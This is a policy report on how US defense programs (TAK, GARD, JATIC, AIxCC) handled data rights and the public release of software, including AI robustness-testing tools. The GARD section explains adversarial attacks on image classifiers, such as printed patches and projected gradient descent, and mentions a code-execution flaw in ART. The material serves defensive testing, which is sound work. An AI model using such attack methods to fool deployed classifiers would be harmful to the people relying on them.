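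Before a defense office publishes anything, officials also review it for classified or otherwise sensitive information. AFSIM's modular design makes this easier, because the classified models of enemy weapons are separate from the unclassified framework. An AI evaluation can be divided the same way. For example, an agency might test whether printed patterns on a vehicle's roof can make a drone's image classifier mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher. The code that loads the pictures and counts the errors reveals little sensitive information, but the patterns that worked are sensitive, at least while the classifier is in use.

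These limits all still apply after an agency pays for wider data rights. An agency that plans to publish a harness should therefore ask about export classification and security review before buying the right to publish it.

### How TAK became public

AFRL also started TAK, the Team Awareness Kit, which shows users' positions on a shared map and lets them exchange messages and plans. The laboratory began developing it for special forces in 2010, according to WFTAK (2024), a federal site for wildfire crews. The Android version is called ATAK.

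At first the government licensed ATAK to selected companies. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Honors Gallery* records 69 licensees at one point, all US companies that had met strict legal requirements. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Air Force expands use of express licensing* describes an online application that cut the paperwork. One licence took 13 business days, whereas most such agreements take months. The number of licences passed 100.

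The government released TAK to the public in stages. The U.S. Army's *Army to host Tactical Assault Kit virtual workshop for industry, federal agencies* (2020) announced that a non-military version, ATAK-CIV, was available on Google Play, together with a kit for writing add-ons. The TAK Product Center now keeps the source code in a public repository, *AndroidTacticalAssaultKit-CIV*, and invites outsiders to contribute improvements. CivTAK (2022) reported that in June 2022 the government also released the source code of TAK Server, which passes data between users.

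Data rights made this possible. The TAK Product Center's *General Development Policies* includes a typical contract clause that requires the contractor and its subcontractors to deliver all source code and documentation with unlimited rights. The contractor must also get written permission before asserting copyright in what it produces. The Army office that runs TAK calls it "critical" that all TAK development contracts take a similar approach.

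But the government had most of these rights long before it published anything. It also had to separate out the parts it could not release, so it now maintains three versions.

| Version | Who may have it | Equivalent distribution statement | What users may do with the packaged program |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAK-MIL | Defense Department and its contractors | D | Use it |
| TAK-GOV | Federal agencies and their contractors | C | Use it |
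| TAK-CIV | The public, after official approval | A | Use it, copy it and pass it on, but not sell it |

Allied governments can buy the military version through government-to-government sales, which the State Department must approve, and can get TAK-GOV through a company with an export licence. The civilian version falls into EAR99, the least restricted category of the Commerce Department's export rules, but it still can't be exported to embargoed countries. Obtaining that classification took some work. CivTAK's *Download ATAK* lists 29 reference numbers beside it, apparently for State Department rulings on which export rules apply.

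The public release came ten years after development began, which is far too long for a test of AI models. An agency could shorten the wait by designing a harness in separate pieces from the start and submitting the harmless ones for review first.

### The trade in add-ons

Companies also write add-ons for TAK at their own expense and keep the rights. Anyone not barred from receiving US exports can use an online service that digitally signs an add-on so that it works with the standard application. The government does not store submissions, and users see a mark showing that the add-on came through this service rather than the official one.

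Most of these companies want to sell something else. Echodyne, for example, makes radars, and its add-on lets users control them and see their data inside ATAK, according to Aviation & Defence Universe. The TAK Product Center says firms less often try to sell an add-on by itself, and privately funded development is less common than development under contract. Still, some private add-ons have become products that military users ask for.

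TAK is good evidence that companies will invest in software around a core that the government has opened to everyone, but weaker evidence that they would pay for the core itself, which taxpayers funded. A firm that sells AI models or cloud computing might gladly write a free add-on for a public evaluation harness, because good test results help it sell its main product. A small firm whose only product is the harness would have to earn its money from consulting, private test sets or support contracts.

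The signing service would suit AI testing well. If outside laboratories could add tests to an agency's harness, a visible label could mark which tests were official, so users would know whose test had produced a score. Critics could then run their own tests without the agency's endorsement.

The TAK Product Center's website now has more than 100,000 active users, according to its *2026 TAK Offsite Media Fact Sheet* (2026). The software itself probably has more, since some people get it elsewhere.

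### When a marking says more than the licence

Even when an agency has unlimited rights, an export ruling and a public distribution statement, a recipient may still hesitate because of a notice printed on the file. Two court cases concern such notices.

The first case arose from a system that warns F-15 pilots of threats and protects the aircraft from them. Boeing delivered technical data to the Air Force with unlimited rights but added a proprietary notice telling third parties that Boeing retained rights in the data. In July 2017 the Air Force ordered Boeing to remove the notice because it was not one of the legends that the DFARS authorizes. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals agreed with the Air Force.

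In December 2020, in *Boeing v. Secretary of the Air Force*, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed the Board's decision. The court held that a contractor may add a notice telling third parties about the rights it retains, even on data to which the government has unlimited rights, as long as the notice does not restrict the government's own rights (*Technically Still Yours*, Inside Government Contracts, 2020). It sent the case back for the Board to decide whether Boeing's notice restricted those rights.

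The parties settled in November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began and before the Board decided the case. The dismissal order, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals' *Appeals of The Boeing Company* (2022), includes their agreement, which contains a new notice stating that the government has unlimited rights and that Boeing owns the data. Recipients outside government may use the data for government contracts, but any other use "requires permission from the U.S. Government or The Boeing Company".

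The "or" lets a recipient get permission from the Air Force without asking Boeing. Suppose the Air Force gives a university laboratory a marked test procedure for contract work, and the laboratory later wants to reproduce it in a journal article. The laboratory needs permission, which the Air Force can give even after the fact. The Air Force can also delete the notice if it approves the data for public release. However, the settlement leaves open whether a recipient who doesn't get permission could be liable to Boeing. A cautious university lawyer would want the Air Force's permission in writing, and if nobody there replies, the article will probably appear without the procedure.

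The contractor lost the second case. FlightSafety International supplied flight simulation products, training services and commercial technical data under two subcontracts for the Air Force (Federal Circuit, 2025). The dispute concerned proprietary markings on 21 drawings, according to the Board opinion by Administrative Judge Herzfeld. FlightSafety had developed the data entirely at private expense, and argued that the government could not challenge the markings without evidence that it had paid for some of the development.

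The court rejected this in February 2025. Butzel's *Recent Federal Circuit Decision Highlights the Need for Federal Contractors to Be* points out that the government's unrestricted right to data needed for operation, maintenance, installation or training applies even to privately funded commercial products. All three of FlightSafety's legends were improper. One described the government's rights as "unrestricted" but also as "limited by" another regulation, as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Contractors may still mark privately funded data if the marking describes the government's rights accurately, according to Bloomberg Law's *FlightSafety’s Data Restrictions Were Improper, Fed. Cir. Rules* (2025).

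Under the ruling, a restrictive legend on a drawing may be wrong even if the manufacturer paid for everything. Someone who receives marked drawings cannot safely decide that alone, because the contracting officer has the contract and the power to challenge the legend.

The two rulings are reasonably consistent. A contractor may tell outsiders what they must not do, but it may not misdescribe what the government can do or allow. Both cases involved technical data rather than software, but the reasoning in *Boeing* probably extends to noncommercial code, because the software clause has similar rules on legends. *FlightSafety* would help less with a commercial evaluation harness. It might let an agency share the operating manual, but the seller's licence would still govern the code.

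### Priced options, escrow and early negotiation

The standard advice is to settle data rights before choosing a supplier. In 2014, GAO warned the F-35 program that a program that does not consider these rights at the start may find critical data and software unavailable or unaffordable years later. But GAO (2025) found that weapon program staff do not always plan properly for the rights they need.

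Early negotiation is difficult because the agency has to guess what it will need. A priced option reduces the guesswork because the supplier agrees in the contract to sell specified rights at a fixed price, and the agency decides later whether to buy them.

Suppose the firm in the helicopter example would sell unlimited rights to its privately developed harness core now for $500,000. It also offers an option that costs $50,000 now and $600,000 more if the Army exercises it within four years. If the Army buys neither and asks later, once several programs depend on the harness, the firm will charge $2 million. These prices are invented. Let *p* be the probability that the Army will need the rights. Ignoring inflation, the expected cost in thousands of dollars is 500 for buying now, 50 + 600*p* for the option and 2,000*p* for waiting.

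| Chance that the Army needs the rights | Buy now | Option | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $500,000 | $62,000 | $40,000 |
| 20% | $500,000 | $170,000 | $400,000 |
| 90% | $500,000 | $590,000 | $1,800,000 |

At these prices, the option is cheapest if the probability is between about 4% and 75%. The range is wide because asking late is expensive. If the Army could easily switch to another harness, asking late would cost less and waiting would make more sense.

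An option has to cover delivery of the code as well as permission to use it. Its deadline should suit the product, because an option that expires before anyone has seriously used the harness has very little value. With SBIR-funded software, the agency can negotiate an option only after the award.

Escrow protects an agency that could not otherwise repair its monitor if the vendor closed. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the agency if a specified event occurs, such as bankruptcy or the end of support. Until then, nobody can read the deposited code, so escrow does not help outside researchers. Release does not automatically widen the licence, so the contract should state what the agency may do with the code afterwards, including whether it may publish it.

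The escrow deposit should include the source code, grading model, prompts, settings and test items, and someone should test it. For example, the agency could ask the escrow company to rebuild the harness once a year and check that it still gives the same results on a stored set of answers.

Contractors object that the government buys more rights than it uses. A firm that sells unlimited rights has to charge for the business it might lose to rivals, even if the agency archives the code and never uses it. Taxpayers pay for that risk, and some firms may not bid at all. GAO's 2025 report gives the objection some support. GAO found that the Defense Department struggles to fully review the intellectual property and data rights it receives, which makes it unlikely that the department is using all of them.

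Unused rights can still save money, because a supplier may charge less for upgrades if it knows that the agency could hire someone else. But the supplier will believe this only if the agency has working code and people who understand it. AFRL has both for AFSIM, and spends millions of dollars a year to keep them. A small program office that buys unlimited rights in a large harness but doesn't budget for any programmers has probably wasted its money.

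The contractors' objection is much weaker for the parts of an evaluation that an agency will certainly use, such as the results, the scoring method and enough test items to check them. The agency could buy the rights to those parts at the start and take a priced option on the rest.

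## Defense programs that published AI testing tools: GARD and JATIC

Two defense programs have paid outside teams to build AI testing software, much of which anyone can now download. One is GARD, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The other is JATIC, run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The contractors often had several reasons to publish, so it is harder to establish why the tools became public.

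### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's solicitation *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) planned 48 months of work on attacks that fool an AI system by changing its input. For example, a sticker might make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Several teams would develop theory and defenses, and one team would build a testbed to measure how well the defenses worked. A company chosen to develop defenses could not also build the testbed, so no company would test its own defenses.

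DARPA told bidders that it wanted at least government purpose rights in software developed with its money, and that it would assume unlimited rights in anything they did not list as restricted. It also expected the testbed to become open source. The winner had to deliver the testbed "in a form usable by other organizations", and every team had to deliver source code and sample input data. Reviewers could mark down a proposal if its intellectual property restrictions would make the technology harder to pass on, so a company that wanted to sell a closed testbed knew before applying that it would be at a disadvantage.

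Two Six Technologies, a Virginia company, won the contract for the testbed and named it Armory. That contract is not public, and an expectation in a solicitation is weaker than a contract term. If DARPA paid for all of the development under the standard defense clause, the government has unlimited rights in Armory and could have published it even if Two Six had refused.

GARD also avoided most of the export and secrecy problems that delayed TAK's release. DARPA told the teams to rely on published attacks, and it excluded military systems and datasets. It expected the work to count as fundamental research, which the Defense Department normally lets researchers publish freely. An agency testing its own targeting software could not adopt all of these restrictions.

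DARPA (2021) announced the release of the tools in December 2021. Besides Armory, they included the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses that IBM had started before GARD. The research organization MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios for Armory. Google Research contributed a set of "test dummies", defenses with known faults that researchers can practise finding. Another release, the APRICOT dataset, helps researchers study printed patches that fool object detectors.

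### One test run with Armory and ART

ART supplies the attacks and Armory organizes the experiment. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether someone could fool its vehicle classifier by altering the digital photographs the classifier receives. The laboratory writes a configuration file that specifies the classifier, photographs, attack and defense. The original version of Armory then starts a container (a packaged software environment that behaves the same way on different computers), runs the test and saves the results, as Two Six Technologies' *Welcome to Armory Testbed* describes.

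In the first stage of the run, the classifier labels 10,000 unaltered photographs. In the second, ART attacks each photograph with projected gradient descent. This method calculates which small change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, makes that change and repeats the calculation. After each step, it trims the total change to a fixed limit, so that a person would barely notice the difference. In the final stage, Armory applies a defense and tests the classifier again. One simple defense is to compress each picture as a JPEG file, which removes some of the fine detail that the attack relies on.

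These results are invented:

| Stage | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 94% |
| Attack, no defense | 20% |
| Attack, standard defense for comparison | 45% |
| Attack, new defense | 57% |

DARPA planned to score defenses in two ways. The first score is the share of the lost accuracy that the defense recovers. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 74 percentage points and the new defense recovered 37 of them, so the score is 37/74, or 0.5. The second score is the new defense's recovery divided by the standard defense's. The standard defense recovered 25 points, so the score is 37/25, or about 1.5. For images, DARPA wanted scores above 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase of the program, rising to 0.95 and 3 in the last. This defense would meet the first-phase goals but not the second-phase goals of 0.7 and 2.

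A good score may mean only that the attack was weak. An attacker who knows about the JPEG compression can look for changes that survive it, and the defended accuracy might then fall back toward 20%. An outsider with Armory can test this by replacing the attack in the configuration file. DARPA noted that researchers often believe a defense works against a range of attacks, then discover that a slightly different attack defeats it.

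Contamination is also less of a problem for this kind of test than for a published list of questions, because ART calculates new changes for each classifier it attacks. A developer could train a classifier on pictures altered by ART, which would make it harder to fool with those methods. But the developer might prepare only for the attacks in the library, so somebody has to keep adding new ones.

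### Why DARPA wanted the tools to be public

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared it to cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and let others try to break them. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast interview from the Open Source Initiative, he gave a military reason for sharing the tools. An enemy that could make privately owned self-driving cars crash could paralyze a city without attacking a military target. Protecting the country therefore meant protecting civilian software too, and Draper wanted developers to have the defenses before large attacks began.

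He also wanted foreign developers to have them. Countries buy software from each other, so a safe American program is of limited use if it runs alongside a vulnerable Canadian one. IBM's ART team was partly based in Ireland. This argument would not apply to every testing tool. A monitor for a secret intelligence system has few civilian users, and publishing it might help an enemy more than anyone else.

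Draper did not choose the open approach alone. The solicitation, which lists a different program manager, Hava Siegelmann, already included the expectation of an open testbed. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he took over shortly before the work began, after his predecessor left unexpectedly. The same DARPA office has also published tools from other research. In a more recent announcement about its work on secure software, DARPA wrote that it provides techniques and tools as open source to researchers, defense companies and the department.

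### Who maintained the tools after GARD

DARPA's funding was due to end in 2024. Draper hoped that an international community would then maintain the tools, with IBM leading work on ART and Two Six on Armory.

ART has many users, but it had a head start because IBM published it in April 2018, ten months before the GARD solicitation. IBM later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI organization. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* quotes Draper as saying that GARD took this existing library and "made it better". Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* listed about 5,700 stars (bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) and 1,276 forks (copies that people made to work on). It dated the latest code change to 12 December 2025.

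Armory attracted much less attention. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a record of the project's activity, lists 183 stars and about 240 downloads in a month. Two Six stopped updating the original version in January 2024 and directed the public to a rewritten one, for which Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* lists 18 stars and 61 downloads in a month. Three people made all 73 changes recorded in one year, and only five people had ever reported a problem or requested a feature.

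These numbers are crude, because a laboratory might download Armory once and use it for years, and automated systems account for some downloads. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, lists Armory and ART among the tools available to researchers. But there is little sign of the large outside community that Draper hoped would maintain Armory.

Armory also continued to receive government money. Two Six Technologies credits both its DARPA contract and a second agreement, from JATIC, for the rewritten version. IBM has also developed a JATIC tool based on ART. JATIC therefore took over at least part of the funding for this work, and nobody yet knows how much of the work would continue if JATIC ended too.

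A security flaw in ART shows why even a popular tool needs maintenance. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a fault in an ART component that loads models from files. An attacker can use a specially prepared file to run commands on the tester's computer. This is a serious flaw in testing software because testers often have to open models made by strangers. It affects every version up to 1.20.1, which Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed as the latest release in June 2026.

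ART's licence lets anyone fix the fault and share the fixed version, but someone still has to pay a programmer to make and test the fix.

### How the JATIC tools fit together

CDAO set up the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) because many defense programs were building their own AI tests, often with tools that did not work together. Bennet (2022) reported that the office asked companies for prototypes on 21 November 2022 and gave them until 3 January 2023 to register. The tools initially covered models that classify images or find objects in them, not chatbots or AI agents.

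The tools share rules for how programs exchange data, models and scores, so the laboratory with the vehicle classifier can write a small adapter for its model and then use the model with several tools. ARiA's DataEval can check whether the test photographs resemble the ones used in training. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) can simulate the effects of a particular camera, such as the blur from a vibrating lens. If the classifier then mistakes an ambulance for a truck, Kitware's Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) can highlight the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer.

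IBM contributed HEART, which the company's *Introduction to HEART* describes as a selection of ART's methods adapted for defense testers. HEART adds guides, records of how each test was run and a simpler interface for people who write little code. It is also public, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the program as long as they keep the copyright notice.

CDAO still runs the program. In July 2026 its website listed JATIC among its current work, and CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* directed defense offices to the tools. ARiA's *DataEval for Testing and Evaluation Engineers* documented a trial version of DataEval 1.1.0 in August 2026, so at least one contractor was still developing its tool.

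### What the asterisks mean

An official 2024 list of 11 JATIC tools, in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, marks five with an asterisk that "indicates existing open-source capability". At least three of the other six are now public, so a missing asterisk does not necessarily mean that a tool is closed.

| Tool in the 2024 list | Developer | Asterisk? | Public now? |
|---|---|---|---|
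| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Yes | Yes, MIT licence |
| Armory | Two Six | Yes | Yes, MIT licence |
| XAI Toolkit (XAITK) | Kitware | Yes | Yes |
| rAI Toolbox, which alters data to test a model | MIT | Yes | Yes |
| Nebari, a data science platform | Quansight | Yes | Yes |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Kitware | No | Yes; its JATIC extension has an Apache 2.0 licence |
| Dataset analysis library | ARiA | No | Yes, as DataEval, MIT licence |
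| jatic toolbox, the shared rules and utilities | MIT | No | Yes, apparently under the name MAITE |
| Terminus, RealLabel and Gradient | MORSE Corp | No | Unclear |

The asterisk probably marks tools that were already open source when JATIC adopted them. It does not show what happened to the others later. (The Apache 2.0 licence in the table is another permissive one, which also deals explicitly with patents.)

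The three MORSE Corp tools may still be confined to government users. Terminus divides data into sets for training and testing, RealLabel checks the data's labels for mistakes, and Gradient turns results into PowerPoint reports. CDAO offered its current tools through a server that required an email address from the military, the federal government or a research center closely tied to the government. A university researcher without such an address could still have downloaded the public tools elsewhere.

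If RealLabel is closed, outsiders can probably manage without it, because they can look for wrong labels by other means. Terminus could matter more, because if it selects the photographs for the test set, an outsider may need either the program or its output to reproduce a score. CDAO could solve that problem by publishing the list of photographs in each set, provided the photographs are public.

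### Negotiated rights under an other transaction agreement

JATIC buys at least some of its tools through Tradewind, a purchasing arrangement for AI. JAIC (2021), the defense AI center whose work CDAO later took over, reported that it and an Army contracting office set up Tradewind in January 2021. They used an other transaction agreement, a contract outside the standard acquisition rules.

In an ordinary defense contract, the DFARS clause sets the data rights unless the parties negotiate otherwise. An other transaction agreement has no such default, so the parties must specify who owns the software, what the government may do with it, whether the contractor must deliver the source code, and who may publish it. They can copy the DFARS categories or write their own terms. Tradewinds advertises "fully negotiable" terms, including the licence for intellectual property and data, to companies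 in its marketplace.

This freedom can help or hinder sharing. Suppose CDAO wants a new tool for finding mislabelled photographs. It could make publication under the MIT licence a condition of payment, or it could accept a private licence for defense employees in return for a lower price. It can negotiate these terms before the award, when several companies may still be competing. But if officials forget to ask for the source code or the right to share it, they cannot rely on a standard clause to provide them.

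The negotiated terms of the JATIC agreements are not public, and the available fragments contain little about rights in the software. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* carries a notice that the government may reproduce and distribute "reprints" for government purposes. "Reprints" appears to mean copies of the article, so the notice does not show that the government has government purpose rights in Kitware's code.

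Two Six Technologies began its JATIC work in 2023 with a direct copy of the public Armory code, according to *Armory open-source strategy*, the company's memo to JATIC's leaders. The company kept the new version on a closed server because CDAO had not fully decided how to handle open source. In the memo, it proposed moving the work to a public GitHub page by the end of the year, once JATIC's leaders accepted the plan.

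The closure was incomplete because Two Six had already put a packaged version on a public software index for other JATIC contractors' convenience. In October 2023 the company released the new library on GitHub. It planned to make the public copy the authoritative one and have the government's server check it for changes about once a minute. JATIC's private notes would stay on the government server, while bug reports from the public would reach both GitHub and the government server. Only Two Six employees could approve changes. Other agencies could use the same arrangement to get outside help with a harness without letting strangers alter the official version.

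### How contractors earn money from free software

Kitware received $2.2 million for a one-year second phase of JATIC work, unrelated to the SBIR phases. The government paid for the time Kitware's engineers spent developing and maintaining XAITK and NRTK, so the company did not have to recover the cost by selling copies.

Kitware would have needed 440 customers to earn the same amount by selling NRTK at a hypothetical price of $5,000 a year. Few organizations need to simulate the effects of a particular military camera, so the company probably gave up little revenue by publishing the code. Public code may also bring it new customers.

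Other companies can earn money from products or services related to a public tool. IBM sells AI products and consulting, and its customers may be more willing to buy AI if they have a way to test it. Companies can also build proprietary products from public components. MetroStar's *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* describes Onyx, a proprietary platform that the company, also a JATIC contractor, built entirely from free and open-source technologies. Permissive licences allow this, so publishing a component does not guarantee that products built from it will be public.

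GARD and JATIC provide little evidence that a small company whose main product is an evaluation harness could survive after publishing it. The contractors known to have published tools in these programs mostly had other income. A larger competitor could also offer the small company's software with better support.

Paying for engineers' time also leaves the public tool dependent on the next contract. An agency could require the contractor to deliver complete build instructions and train a second team before funding ends. That would cost more at the start, but another company could then take over without spending months learning the code.

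### Why some of the tools became public

Starting from open-source code did not guarantee that a tool would be published, and it was not necessary for publication. The MIT licence did not require Two Six to publish its JATIC version of Armory, and the company kept that version on a closed server for much of 2023. The original Armory was a new program, and Two Six published it under the MIT licence from the beginning.

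The best evidence is the change in Armory's treatment during 2023. The company, the licence and the starting code were the same before and after the release, but CDAO's policy became clearer. This suggests that a decision by officials can determine whether a tool becomes public. However, the evidence comes from Two Six's own account, and the company wanted to publish. A company that earned its money from licences might not have proposed the plan.

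It is much harder to separate the effect of the contract from the effect of the contractor's business. In GARD, DARPA asked for an open testbed and chose a company willing to build one. Companies that wanted to sell a closed testbed may not have applied, so the published results cannot show how many the requirement discouraged. In JATIC, MORSE Corp may have kept its tools closed because of its agreement, its business plans or CDAO's preference. Perhaps nobody saw enough outside demand to justify the work of releasing them.

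CDAO could answer part of this question by publishing the intellectual property terms of the JATIC agreements, with prices removed. If MORSE's agreement gave the government the right to publish and Kitware's did not, the terms could not explain why Kitware's tools are public and MORSE's may not be. The terms would be a much more convincing explanation if only Kitware's agreement required publication.

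## The AI Cyber Challenge: publication as a condition of the prize

Outsiders cannot read most of the GARD and JATIC agreements that might explain why those tools became public. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, is easier to study because DARPA published its terms. Teams had to agree to release their systems under an approved open-source licence before they could accept a semifinal prize or enter the final.

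Each entry was a "cyber reasoning system", a program that uses language models and older techniques to find and repair flaws in other software without human help. For example, if the organizers planted a flaw in a real program that reads PDF files, a system could score by producing a file that crashed the program, and score more by changing the source code so that the file did no harm and the program still worked. The entries were security tools, not evaluations of AI, but the competition's licence terms matter here because an agency could also apply them to a harness or a monitor.

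### What the finalists had to publish

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required each finalist to publish its semifinal entry from August 2024 and its final entry from August 2025 within two weeks of the final. Teams could choose any licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which reviews licences against a standard definition of open source. The requirement covered all code and models a team made for the contest, but not intellectual property from before the kickoff in March 2024 or commercial products that a system relied on.

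Finalists also had to give DARPA everything needed to build and run their systems. Under the rules, DARPA might publish a system itself if the team was late to do so, so a team that changed its mind about publishing after winning would have gained little by stalling. DARPA also avoided the problem Wheeler found in ordinary contracts, where an agency has a right to source code but no copy of it.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) explicitly required teams that trained their own models to publish the weights, but they could choose to share the training data only with the organizers. Under an ordinary defense contract, the government and the contractor might first have to argue about whether the weights were software.

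The teams kept ownership of their work. The rules contain no clause transferring it, and the statute behind the contest, 15 U.S.C. 3719, bars the government from gaining an interest in an entrant's intellectual property without written consent. DARPA did not need the DFARS licence categories, because an open-source licence gives the government the same permissions as everyone else.

Much of the computing was free to the teams. DARPA gave each finalist $100,000 of cloud computing for development. In the scored round, each system could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, after giving $5,000 to each semifinal team. Microsoft contributed cloud credits. Axios reported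 more than $1 million from each company, but DARPA's figures come to only about $560,000 each for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even with 42 semifinal teams.

### The prizes and the results

The prize fund grew during the contest. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) put it at $18.5 million at launch, which is consistent with five semifinal prizes of $2 million each and $8.5 million for the final. DARPA then added two more $2 million semifinal prizes and seven $1 million small-business prizes, for a total of $29.5 million.

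| Finalist | Total prizes | Final score | Planned release of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $6 million | 392.8 | 8 August 2025 |
| Trail of Bits | $6 million | 219.4 | 8 August |
| Theori | $3.5 million | 210.7 | 8 August |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $2 million | 153.7 | 10 August |
| Shellphish | $3 million | 135.9 | 8 August |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $3 million | 105.0 | 24 August |
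| Lacrosse | $3 million | 9.6 | 24 August |

The other $3 million went to small businesses that did not reach the final. After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that integrated their technology into real infrastructure software, which would bring the total to $30.9 million. Helen Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that helped report the real flaws, puts the total at $30.5 million.

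*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a presentation by program manager Carney, gives the release dates. Four teams published their systems on the day of the announcement, and DARPA (2025) reported on 22 September that all seven systems were available. GARD's tools took much longer to appear, but they had no fixed deadline.

In the final, the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). Other accounts give 77% and 61%, because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gives 59% and 43%, but those figures match the description of the third practice round in Nextgov's *DARPA prepares to assess top teams in DEF CON AI-cyber competition* (2025).

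The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 on the day. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25 in *SoK*, an academic review of the contest. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27, all of which engineers reproduced, though some turned out not to be security problems. The number of entrants is also uncertain. The review and Woeste give 42 teams, while Trail of Bits wrote that 39 competed in the semifinal. Perhaps three teams registered but never submitted a working system.

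### Small-business money without SBIR

DARPA originally planned to pay small firms through the SBIR program. At the launch, DARPA (2023) said it would choose up to seven of them from proposals to an SBIR solicitation, and DARPA's *AIxCC News (9-29-23)* (2023) directed applicants to a Phase II template. If those awards had required firms to publish, they would probably have violated the ban on making firms give up their SBIR data rights. DARPA might have argued that the requirement came with the later semifinal prize, which a firm could refuse.

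The question became moot when DARPA cancelled the solicitation on 13 December 2023. DARPA had reopened it on 26 October, the same day it updated the contest's open-source requirements. A prize competition replaced the solicitation, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023), which did not give a reason. The dates make a conflict over data rights a plausible reason, but DARPA was also reorganizing the contest's schedule at the time.

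The $7 million that small firms received in March 2024 was therefore prize money, and SBIR data rights did not apply to the work it supported. If a firm built on code from an earlier SBIR contract, that code kept its protection and counted as existing intellectual property, which the firm did not have to publish.

Each winner got $1 million for a paper of up to 20 pages describing the system it meant to build. Accepting the money did not oblige a firm to publish anything, although the judges gave 10% of the marks for its open-source strategy. Four of the seven winners reached the final, where they took on the duty to publish. The other three (Zellic, PANACEA and GrammaTech's team VERSATIL, according to DARPA's list) could keep their work private.

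The three million dollars in early prizes carried no duty to publish, but it let small firms compete without first finding an investor, who might well have objected to giving the code away. A contest normally pays only after the work is done, and a small firm may not be able to wait that long.

### Public code that was hard to run

Seven months after the final, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described all seven systems as "largely unusable outside their original teams". The contest guide had required each system to start with a single command, much as Wheeler recommends, but that command set up the system in the contest's cloud environment, which the organizers shut down afterwards. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines there. The systems were also hard to take apart, so a researcher who wanted to combine one team's flaw finder with another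 team's repair tool would have had to rewrite one of them.

"Unusable" is a little strong, since three teams had by then released versions that run on a single machine and a fourth had published instructions for running its system that way. Still, the winning system was among those with no local version. The paper, which the leader of Team Atlanta co-wrote, also promotes its own remedy, a free framework called OSS-CRS for running such systems on ordinary computers.

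Chin and colleagues needed only a little over eight person-days to move three of Atlantis's flaw-finding components to the new framework, though they left out some secondary parts. They then ran the components on one machine, with $50 of language model use for each project, and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. People unfamiliar with the code would have needed longer to adapt it. Even so, requiring every finalist to do this before the final payment would probably have cost DARPA a tiny fraction of the prize money.

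The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body that advised DARPA, set up a working group to host the systems after the contest. It now hosts OSS-CRS and the Fuzzing Brain team's system, and has accepted a third tool. Woeste reports that the Fuzzing Brain team has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that maintainers have repaired 36 of them. Team Atlanta has found 25 using OSS-CRS, and 42-b3yond-6ug has found 22.

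All of these later discoveries came from the teams that built the systems. They show that the tools still work and that open-source projects benefit from them, but a team could have made the same discoveries with private code. There is much less evidence that unrelated companies or agencies have adopted the systems.

Publication has been more clearly useful for understanding the scores. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of all seven systems along with the contest's records. They found that the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori had stopped working partway through the final, and that a bug in how 42-b3yond-6ug's system submitted repairs explained its low repair score. Team Atlanta won partly because its system kept running. Someone who saw only the scoreboard might have concluded that the team's methods for finding flaws were nearly twice as good as anyone else's. The reviewers were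 partly insiders, though, since several had worked on the competing systems and the group obtained some records before public release.

It is harder to tell whether the published systems earn their makers any money. Trail of Bits told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would use part of its winnings to maintain its system, Buttercup. The company also does paid research, including work for the UK's AI Security Institute, so it does not depend on selling Buttercup. Team Atlanta planned to give much of its final prize to Georgia Tech. One of DARPA's stated aims was to "seed the next generation of software companies", but using prize money to maintain a system does not yet make it a business.

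### Who may have stayed away

About 40 teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge, which required winners to publish their work, and the finalists built systems that could find real flaws in widely used software. This is good evidence that a contest can require publication and still succeed, but much weaker evidence that the requirement deterred nobody.

The prizes were generous. If all entrants had been equally likely to win, each would have had about a one-in-six chance of winning at least $2 million in the semifinal. Lacrosse finished last in the final, with 9.6 points, and still received $3 million in total. A firm might agree to publish a system for that sum but refuse for a $200,000 contract.

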